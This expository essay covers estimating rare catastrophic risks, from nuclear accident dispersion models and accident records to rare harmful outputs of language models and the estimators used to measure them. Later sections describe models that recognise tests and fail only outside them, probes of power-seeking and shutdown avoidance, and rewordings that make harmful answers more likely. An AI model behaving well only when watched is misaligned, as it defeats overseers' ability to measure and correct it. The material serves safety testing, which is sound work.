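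One check of how stable results were for different kinds of weather compared three Latin hypercube samples. The results differed by about 1 percent on average, and the largest difference, 8.5 percent, was at the 99th percentile.

For early fatalities, a repeat of the original 865 runs with simple random sampling agreed with the first version within 2 miles of the plant. Both were less reliable farther out, where fewer than 10 percent of runs showed any risk. If 5 percent of 865 runs show a risk, only about 43 runs provide information about its size, and chance alone typically shifts that count by about 15 percent.

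Sallaberry and colleagues also picked one low, one medium and one high release to represent all 865. The three reproduced the original range of cancer risks within 50 miles up to about the 80th percentile. Above that, they gave slightly lower risks than the full set, as one would expect when the worst case in the sample is only fairly bad.

Agreement between repeated estimates is weak evidence about outcomes too rare for the samples to capture. If an outcome has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each run, three samples of 1,000 runs will agree because they all miss it 97 percent of the time. Importance sampling has the same problem if its proposal distribution leaves out one way to fail. The repeats also use the same census, dose-response model and program, so they can agree even when one of these is wrong.

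A more informative version of the test is to enlarge the sample and track how the peak changes. If harm has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2, each doubling of the sample raises the typical peak by about 41 percent. If the peak is still rising like this at the largest sample an analyst can obtain, the analyst should report it as a lower limit. A peak that has levelled off is more reassuring, but the sample could still have missed a rare group of worse cases.

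### Running a different model

Critics have called the straight-line plume model in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programs too simple. In the commission's *Comparison of Average Transport and Dispersion* (2004), Molenkamp and colleagues tested the plume model, MACCS2, against a three-dimensional model, LODI, by simulating releases from a site on the southern Great Plains. MACCS2 used weather from a single ground station, while LODI used 100 ground stations and 15 sites that measured conditions higher up.

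The comparison covered the yearly average amounts of material in the air and on the ground, in rings 10, 20, 50 and 100 miles from the release. The plume model's averages were between 0.64 and 1.58 times LODI's, with the higher ratios at 10 miles and the lower ones at 50 and 100. A model with this bias would tend to overstate early deaths near a plant and understate cancers in a distant city. With the rings split into 16 compass directions, 21 of the 192 values differed by more than a factor of two, and two of them by more than a factor of three.

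Molenkamp and colleagues chose the site for its unusually complete weather measurements, though they would have preferred more varied terrain. Indian Point is in a river valley among hills, where a straight plume is a less natural assumption.

In 2022, Clayton and colleagues made a broader comparison for five sites and two releases, using HYSPLIT, a three-dimensional model from NOAA. The table shows HYSPLIT's yearly average divided by the plume model's, averaged over the sites.

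| Result | Release mostly in one puff | Small, slow release |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk within 30 miles | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Cancer risk from 30 to 500 miles | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Area of contaminated land | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Early-fatality risk | 9.8 | No early deaths |

The sentence that reports the ratio of 9.8 is garbled, so it is slightly uncertain which figure is higher, but the paper's definition of the ratio means it is HYSPLIT's. A large gap is plausible here because a modest difference in dose can move many people across the threshold for early death.

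These results suggest that the plume model understates average cancer risks by a factor of about two, if HYSPLIT is closer to the truth. They are much weaker evidence about peaks. Clayton and colleagues warn that the models may agree far less on individual weather trials, and they found that the models' 5th and 95th percentiles often differed more than their means. Averaging over a year hides many errors, because an hour when the plume model wrongly sends the release over a city can be offset by an hour when it wrongly sends the release away. But a straight-line model cannot represent some weather at all, such as a sea breeze that carries a plume back over a town it has already crossed.

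A comparison between models also can't reveal an error they share. In the 2004 study, all the models used the same 610 starting hours, which MACCS2 had selected from the year, so if that selection missed the worst hour, every model missed it.

Running HYSPLIT for the peak is possible but takes a lot of computing. Clayton and colleagues needed 36 hours on 720 processors for each site just to calculate where the material went. A faster approach would be to run the plume model for every hour of the year, then run HYSPLIT for the worst few dozen hours and a random selection of the others. The random hours are meant to catch dangerous weather that the plume model misses.

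### Changing one input at a time

If a new estimate is higher than an old one, it helps to know which change raised it. An analyst can find out in three steps:

1. Run the old program with the old inputs and check that it reproduces the published result.
2. Update one input, record the mean, a high percentile and the peak, and restore the old value before updating the next input.
3. Start again from the fully updated calculation and put back one old input at a time.

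The third step is necessary because the effect of one update can depend on the others. With the MACCS formula for early deaths and a half-lethal dose of 5.1 sieverts, raising a person's dose from 3 to 4 sieverts multiplies the risk of death by 3.9. If the analyst has already lowered the half-lethal dose to 3.8 sieverts, the same increase multiplies the risk by only 3.1. Because neither number alone is the true effect of the dose, reporting both is more honest than choosing one order of updates and presenting the result as a complete explanation.

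Eight inputs changed between Sandia's 1982 calculation for Indian Point and Lyman's in 2004. Changing one input at a time, starting from each calculation in turn, would take 18 runs, including the two original calculations, while testing every combination would take 256. Recording the peak number of cancer deaths in each run would probably show whether weather sampling explains most of the unexplained rise in those deaths.

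Clayton and colleagues used this approach for weather data. They kept the model fixed and compared three sets of 2008 weather records for the same river-valley site. Total rainfall was 42 inches in one set, 40 in another and 16 in the third. An analyst using the driest set could miss much of the rain behind the worst cases, even after running the model on every hour in the set. Repeating the calculation with new random seeds would not reveal the missing rain.

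Some reruns check whether an old study's conclusions still hold. In *MELCOR 2.2 Benchmarks of Peach Bottom NUREG/CR-7155 Uncertainty Analysis*, Wagner, Faucett and colleagues (2020) did this by repeating three of the old SOARCA runs with a newer version of MELCOR, the program that simulates the meltdown itself, and a plant model with more than a dozen corrections and additions. Changing everything together is a reasonable way to check the old conclusions, but a poor way to measure how much each change contributed.

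A convergence test can miss an error that every run shares, as the list of corrections to the old reactor model shows. The model took its figure for heat loss from the reactor vessel straight from the plant's safety report. Whoever copied the figure apparently didn't realize that it already accounted for the insulation. The corrected value is about ten times higher. All 865 original runs contained the mistake, so they could agree perfectly and still be wrong. The corrections did not all push the estimate in the same direction. Another one requires the melted core to be hotter before it spreads across the floor towards the containment wall, which should make that kind of failure slower or less likely.

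This test measures how much an input affects the estimate, but it can't show which value is right. It also covers only the inputs the analyst thinks to change. Neither Sandia nor Lyman included the spent-fuel pools, so no series of runs going from one calculation to the other would reveal what the pools could add.

### Comparing the estimate with real accidents

Suppose an analyst estimates that a harm has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year, but the true chance is 1 in 20. A 20-year record without the harm still occurs 36 percent of the time:

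$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Suppose a model estimates a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, and 20 years pass without one. The chance of that clean record is 82 percent if the estimate is right and 36 percent if the true yearly chance is 5 percent. The record is therefore only 2.3 times as likely under the lower figure, and someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should end up just 70 percent confident in the lower one. If the true yearly chance were 5 percent, the probability of a clean record would not fall below 5 percent until year 59.

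A single event can be much stronger evidence than a clean record. A harm is 1,000 times as likely to occur in the first year if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000 than if it is 1 in a million, so seeing it that early strongly favors the higher estimate. This is why the accident record of the world's nuclear reactors is useful, even though it contains only a few severe accidents.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, up to the end of 2012. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years, up to the end of 2011. They treated the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident because the same tsunami caused them. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of such accidents, and the two counts share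 only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

| Source of the figure | Core damage or melt, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Observed, Raju | 1 in 1,900 |
| Observed, Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 2,500 |
| Observed, Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,700 |
| Calculated, Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculated, later German and American studies | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 |
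| Calculated, Areva's EPR design | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Calculated, Westinghouse's AP1000 design | 1 in 2 million |
| Calculated, Russian reactors at Kudankulam, India | 1 in 10 million |

The disagreement over what to count changes the observed rate by a factor of two, which is much less than the gap between the observed rates and the lowest calculated ones. Chance also makes the observed rate uncertain, and Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. If the 1975 figure had been right for every reactor, the expected number of melts would have been 0.7, and the chance of four or more would have been less than 1 percent. But at least one later study calculated a higher rate for a particular plant than the observed world average, so the calculations were not always too low.

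Raju explains how assuming that backups fail independently can make an estimate too low. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. According to *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021), the calculated frequency of core damage is also too low if analysts assume that the share of dangerous events that end in core damage equals the long-run probability that the plant's protections are unavailable.

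#### Whether newer reactors are an exception

Raju put the probability that the AP1000 figure was right at about 1 in a trillion, even after counting Fukushima once and letting the accident rate fall steadily as the industry gained experience. The falling rate tests an objection from defenders of the calculations, who argue that we can learn little about new reactors from old ones because the industry has learned from each accident.

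That result is less decisive than it looks because Raju assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50. The AP1000 figure is about 1,000 times lower than Raju's observed average, so the assumption nearly rules it out before any data are considered. If safety had improved 50-fold to reach the AP1000 figure, the expected number of accidents in the whole history of nuclear power would be about 0.1. The calculation convincingly shows that the world's reactors have not been that safe, but not whether a new design could be. By the rule of three, confirming the AP1000 figure from experience alone would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident.

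The evidence that the nuclear industry has learned from experience is mixed. In the larger of the two datasets used in Rose and Sweeting's *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), the rate of all known incidents fell from about 1 in 100 per reactor-year in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. The smaller dataset showed no clear improvement. In March 2016, Rose and Sweeting warned that more than one core melt could occur in the following decade. A decade without any would be only weak evidence against their estimated melt rate, because at that rate 443 reactors would have about a 30 percent chance of going ten years without one.

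#### The record of losses

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied the size of accidents as well as their number. They collected 174 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities and estimated the harm from each in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Among events that cost at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail became much heavier, with a power-law exponent of about 0.55, and Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the damage in the data.

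The largest losses from nuclear accidents grew even as the median loss fell. Anyone who judged progress by the typical accident would have concluded that nuclear power was becoming much safer. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting of small events after Three Mile Island may explain part of the fall in the median, but it would not explain the growth in the largest losses.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette first estimated a 50 percent chance of a nuclear accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Their later paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), used 216 events and estimated the same chance within 60 to 150 years. Adding a few dozen events and revising the analysis made the period up to three times as long. The average loss is even less certain, because with so heavy a tail it depends on where the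 analyst caps the largest possible accident. It was about $1.5 billion a year with Fukushima as the maximum, and $5.5 billion with a maximum ten times higher.

Specialists in reactor risk object that comparing their calculations with the historical record is unfair, because the calculations often cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, while the record also includes earthquakes and floods. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that such calculations underestimate the total risk. The defence doesn't apply to the figures for the EPR and AP1000, which include external hazards. Some experts add that each reactor is unique, so no common accident rate exists. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem and still find stable patterns in their losses.

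The accident record can show that a calculated probability is too low, but it is a much poorer test of the worst consequences. None of these accidents sent a large radioactive release over a city in heavy rain, so none tests Lyman's peak estimate for Indian Point.

### The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

A calculation may pass every available test and still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk when the risk is very small. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then

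$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion supplies only the first number, *P*(*X* | *A*). Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion instead, the answer would hardly change.

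A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. Long arguments have more places for errors. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

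The same kind of mistake can also lead people to underestimate the size of an event. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics but applied it too narrowly, leaving out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The explosion reached 15 megatons.

One objection is that a flaw could equally mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the argument would make every action look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that the argument itself is wrong, weighting the two answers accordingly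 still gives about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the value of the second term. Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" of the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In the example above, reducing that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million lowers the total from one in a million to 1.1 in a billion, almost exactly the report's estimate. Retraction rates don't help estimate it, because most flaws in scientific papers don't conceal a disaster. Other researchers later found a flaw in the Brookhaven argument, which had ignored that only people on surviving planets can observe their planet's survival. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

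The formula can't supply a better estimate by itself, but it is a good reason to distrust extremely small ones. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure may be correct if the theory is right, but no one can be that sure of the theory. Adding independent arguments helps more than making the estimate more precise. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings used three lines of argument, so that if the earlier ones failed, the later ones would still show that the danger was limited.

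For reactors, the accident record can replace part of the guesswork. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the calculation for the AP1000 has missed something important, and that in this case the design is only as safe as Rose and Sweeting's historical average. The combined estimate is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{3{,}700} \approx \frac{1}{36{,}000}$$

per reactor-year, more than 50 times the calculated figure. The 10 percent is still a judgement, but readers can replace it with their own. At 1 percent, the estimate would still be about six times the calculated one.

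## Rare failures of AI models

Nobody can stage a reactor accident to see what happens, but a developer can put questions to a language model thousands of times before releasing it. That is still far less than the public will use it. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million queries. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries turns up even one such answer is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

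A failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone.

By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, so the model could still fail about 300,000 times in a billion queries. Showing by direct testing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million answers without a failure, and a person or a program would have to check each one.

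### Rare questions and rare answers

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and normally picks each token at random from probabilities that it calculates. The same query can therefore get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. The overall failure rate is the average of this over all queries:

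$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x)$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of queries that are query *x*, and *p*(*x*) is its elicitation probability.

Two models can have the same average failure rate but pose different risks. Suppose model A always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given query. Repeating a single query 3 million times would probably expose B's failures, but it would expose A's only if the tester happened to pick a query that A fails on. Anyone who finds such a query can get the harmful answer from A on demand, while a user of B would have to ask about a million times.

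Most safety tests vary the queries and take only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead studied rare answers to the same query. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain bank details. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

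| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged which answers were harmful. With this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge can inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. The figure for Olmo-3 suggests the judge was more accurate than that. If false alarms are about equally common for every model, they can explain at most 17.9 percentage points of each result, so most of the rise for the Llama and Qwen models is probably real.

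### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

Even a query that never failed in a test has some probability of producing a harmful output, called its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that the test was too small to show. Measuring them often takes little compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any given text. They can therefore calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without generating responses until it appears.

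They found that the largest elicitation probability grows in a regular way with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the test. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail, a standard case in extreme value theory. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score above each one.

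In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, −ln *Q* is 12 for the top 1 in 100 and 9 for the top 1 in 1,000. This value falls by a quarter when the number of queries increases tenfold, and the forecast applies the same proportional fall to each further tenfold increase.

| One query in | Fails at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 163,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 8,100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 850 | Forecast |
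| 100,000 | 1 time in 160 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 45 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to a few queries. If the rate in the second row had been 1 in 22,000 instead of 1 in 8,100, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 160.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a curve. One is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, which is the peak for a given amount of use. Another is the share of queries above some threshold, such as those that fail more than half the time. They also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* answers is harmful:

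$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The probability of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when each query looks safe. If each of 500,000 independent queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the probability of at least one failure is over 99 percent.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a language model generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the peak among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the peak among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual peak 86 percent of the time.

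Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts for the peak were within a factor of ten, and the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Typical queries were again a poor guide to extreme ones, since a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the queries put the peak too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail fit.

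Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tried it on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the standing instructions that a business might give the model. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, its forecast of the peak probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. They note that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

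None of the experiments extended the curve by more than a factor of about a thousand, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones extends it by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic scale, which seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

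Angell and colleagues tested a more modest forecast. They had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, estimated the elicitation probability of all 7,725 versions, and used 30 percent of them to predict the highest probability among the rest. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups.

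### Five ways to estimate one tiny probability

A forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, but sampling answers until a one-in-a-million failure appears is slow. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced the problem of estimating such small probabilities for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always produced the most likely next token, so only the input was random. They estimated how often random text would make a model produce one chosen token. One of their methods was importance sampling, with a search for inputs that trigger the token. Another split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turns *n* real cases into *n*² artificial ones.

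Five methods followed in 2026. Most of them fix the query and estimate how often its random answers go wrong.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model under test that gives harmful answers more often, then apply the usual weights to correct for the difference. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do the same but build the altered model in many small rounds. Each round makes the failure more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

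Path sampling comes from physics, where researchers use it to study unlikely changes in molecules. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They start with a finished text, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. They keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours texts with the property they are looking for. They repeat this with weaker and stronger preferences, pool all the texts, and weight them to correct for the preference.

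Weighted ensemble sampling, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes which unfinished answers the model continues, without changing the model itself. Suppose 100 answers are in progress, each with a weight of 1 percent, and two of them look worrying. The program copies those two until there are 50 and thins the 98 harmless ones to 50. Each worrying answer now has a weight of 0.04 percent and each harmless one 1.96 percent, so the groups keep their original totals of 2 and 98 percent. The model continues all 100 answers, and the program regroups them at the next checkpoint. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

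In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) return to Wu and Hilton's problem with random inputs. They apply splitting to the model's internal activity just before it outputs a token. The levels measure how far the chosen token scores above or below the highest-scoring other token. The splitting is adaptive because the program picks each new level from the scores it has reached so far.

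| Method | Models tested | Rare event | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, April | Five small chat models | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, September | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Chosen words, profanity | About 1 in a billion |
| Dorman and colleagues, February | A children's-story model | Stories that are hard to read or very unlikely | No independent check of the far tail |
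| Liu and colleagues, October | A children's-story model, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic stories, harmful answers | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu, July | Three models with one to four layers | One chosen token | About 1 in a billion |

The methods that estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion did so only for harmless events, such as the appearance of a chosen word. The methods applied to real harms estimated only much more common failures. The models tested are all far smaller than the ones most people now use, and none of the tests covered agents that act over many steps.

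### How much work the estimators save

Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the gain was larger for rarer behaviour. They could estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. When failures are much rarer than that, 10,000 ordinary answers contain none to compare with, so the accuracy of the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, is unknown.

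When Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own, it did much worse. They used a story opening that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, and gave each method 14,336 samples per run. With that many samples, plain sampling has a typical error of 2.4 times the true probability. The estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied by 3 times the true probability, which is slightly worse than plain sampling. The test used one prompt on a tiny model and was run by the developers of a rival method, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that the saving depends on how well the altered model suits the task.

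The best version of weighted ensemble sampling had a typical error of 1.6 times the true probability, the same as plain sampling would have with 2.2 times as many samples. This small gain depended on how the program grouped the unfinished stories. Grouping them by the model's internal activity early on and by a toxicity score later worked well. Using the toxicity score throughout made the method less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping made it about a fifth as efficient. The choice of grouping affects efficiency but does not bias the estimate.

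Liu and colleagues also report that the average of 40 runs came within 1 to 4 percent of the reference value for their better versions. Those figures mean very little because the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, which makes it uncertain by nearly 30 percent. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where failures were as common as 1 in 26, their estimates varied about as much as plain sampling would have.

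Yang and colleagues report the largest savings in computing. For a chosen word with a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method reduced the computing needed by a median factor of about 5,700, counting the computing used to build the altered model. With only 128 samples after building that model, 95 percent of the estimates for GPT-2 were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value.

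The method is wasteful for common events. Yang and colleagues estimated how often three ordinary words appear in a given order, which happens about once in 390 texts. Their method needed one-twelfth as many samples as plain sampling but about 59 times as much computing, nearly all of it used to build the altered model. For rarer words, which appeared in order about once in 800,000 texts, the method gave a 35-fold saving. The saving was smaller for events that can happen in more ways. When the words could appear in any order, it was 11-fold at best.

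Yang and colleagues could check such tiny probabilities using a method that works for single words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears, even from a text that never contains it. No similar method exists for an event like "the agent deleted important data". Checking an estimate of one in a billion for that event to within 10 percent would take about 100 billion attempts by plain sampling.

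### Failures the altered model never shows

The weight of an answer is a product with one factor for every token, so small differences build up. If the altered model makes every token of a 50-token answer 10 percent less likely than the original does, the weight of that answer is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{50} \approx 194$$

If the altered model makes every token 10 percent more likely, the weight is 0.0085. Small differences in how much the altered model changes token probabilities can make one answer's weight more than 20,000 times another's.

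The greater danger is that the altered model readily produces one kind of failure but misses others, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. As with the power grid that can fail from cold as well as heat, the estimate is then too low, even though the effective sample size still looks adequate.

Yang and colleagues show that their own method can also underestimate risk. If the penalty is too weak, the altered model collapses onto a few easy ways of failing and the estimates come out far too low, while too strong a penalty leaves failures too rare to study. They adjust the penalty automatically using the effective sample size, but warn that this can't reveal failures that no sample has contained. In their experiments, they could also steer the search with the probability of the chosen word itself, which is a nearly ideal guide. For a complicated harm, someone has to choose a substitute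 for that probability, and a substitute that ignores some way of failing will lead the altered model away from that failure.

Path sampling can also get stuck, because each new text keeps part of the previous one. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' method with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own. The method did well for moderately rare words but found no examples of words rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

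An altered model can also become outdated when the definition of harm widens. Liu and colleagues set each method up for extremely toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. Under the widest definition, the true probability was 2.9 in 10,000. The samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 in 10,000 because the altered model was specialised for the worst stories. Weighted ensemble sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000 because its stories come from the original model. Developers revise their definitions of harm, and anyone who recalculates an old estimate under a wider definition should draw new samples if the old ones came from an altered model.

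### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Choosing the best estimator requires deciding how bad each error is, and common measures penalize underestimates lightly. Under squared relative error, for example, an estimate ten times too high scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores only 1. For one very rare word, Yang and colleagues found that this measure showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling just where their estimates were worst, scattered and mostly too low. They measure error in orders of magnitude instead, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

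An infinite penalty makes it impossible to average over many events. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, it is

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when *p* is zero. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for estimates that are too low than for those that are too high. An estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when α is 2. The penalty also includes a factor of *q*<sup>α−2</sup>, so that the same relative error counts about equally for a 1-in-100,000 event and a 1-in-a-billion event.

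The best method depended on α, which sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. With roughly equal penalties, adaptive splitting beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. With heavier penalties for low estimates, recombination won because its estimates are usually too high. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The reference values for these tokens are also uncertain, because they come from about 4 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times.

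Underestimating the worst case is a more serious error than overestimating it. Still, a method that happens to overestimate is a poor way to build in caution, because nobody knows how large the margin is for a new model. Using the more accurate method and adding a stated safety factor would be better. Adaptive splitting is also limited because the internal states it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type.

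### Users who ask differently

All these estimates are based on the queries in the test. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make this roughly true. But people find new uses for a model as it improves, and someone who wants a harmful answer can keep changing the query after each refusal.

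Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to about 1 in 5 with the worst of 25 rewordings. They confirmed by plain sampling that the riskiest rewordings quickly produce harmful answers. The very low estimates for the original wordings are less certain, because under-coverage could have made them too low.

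A test that used only the original wording would have missed this almost entirely, no matter how many answers it sampled. It therefore makes sense to use part of a fixed testing budget to try more wordings, not only to collect more answers to each.

Developers can also search directly for queries that make a model fail. This finds problems that random queries would miss, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can also miss common ones by trying the wrong kinds of queries.

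### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The tester then samples mostly cases in which the model behaves well.

Suppose a model fails in 1 of 1,000 real tasks, recognises 99 percent of tests, and never fails in a test it has recognised. The failure rate in testing is

$$0.001 \times (1-0.99) = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. A run of 10,000 tests would contain no failures about 90 percent of the time. A run of 10 million would measure the rate quite precisely, at a hundredth of its real value.

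Better estimators don't help. Importance sampling with an altered model gives the probability that the original model fails *on that test query*, so it would also give 1 in 100,000. Weights could correct the result if the tester could identify and exclude the tests the model had recognised, but not if the model recognised every test.

The tests themselves have to become more realistic. Queries copied from real use should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, and tests of agents would also need convincing files, websites and tools. Testers could also compare failure rates between artificial-looking and realistic tests. If the rate rises as the tests become more realistic, the measured average probably understates the failure rate in real use.

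### Harms the judge misses

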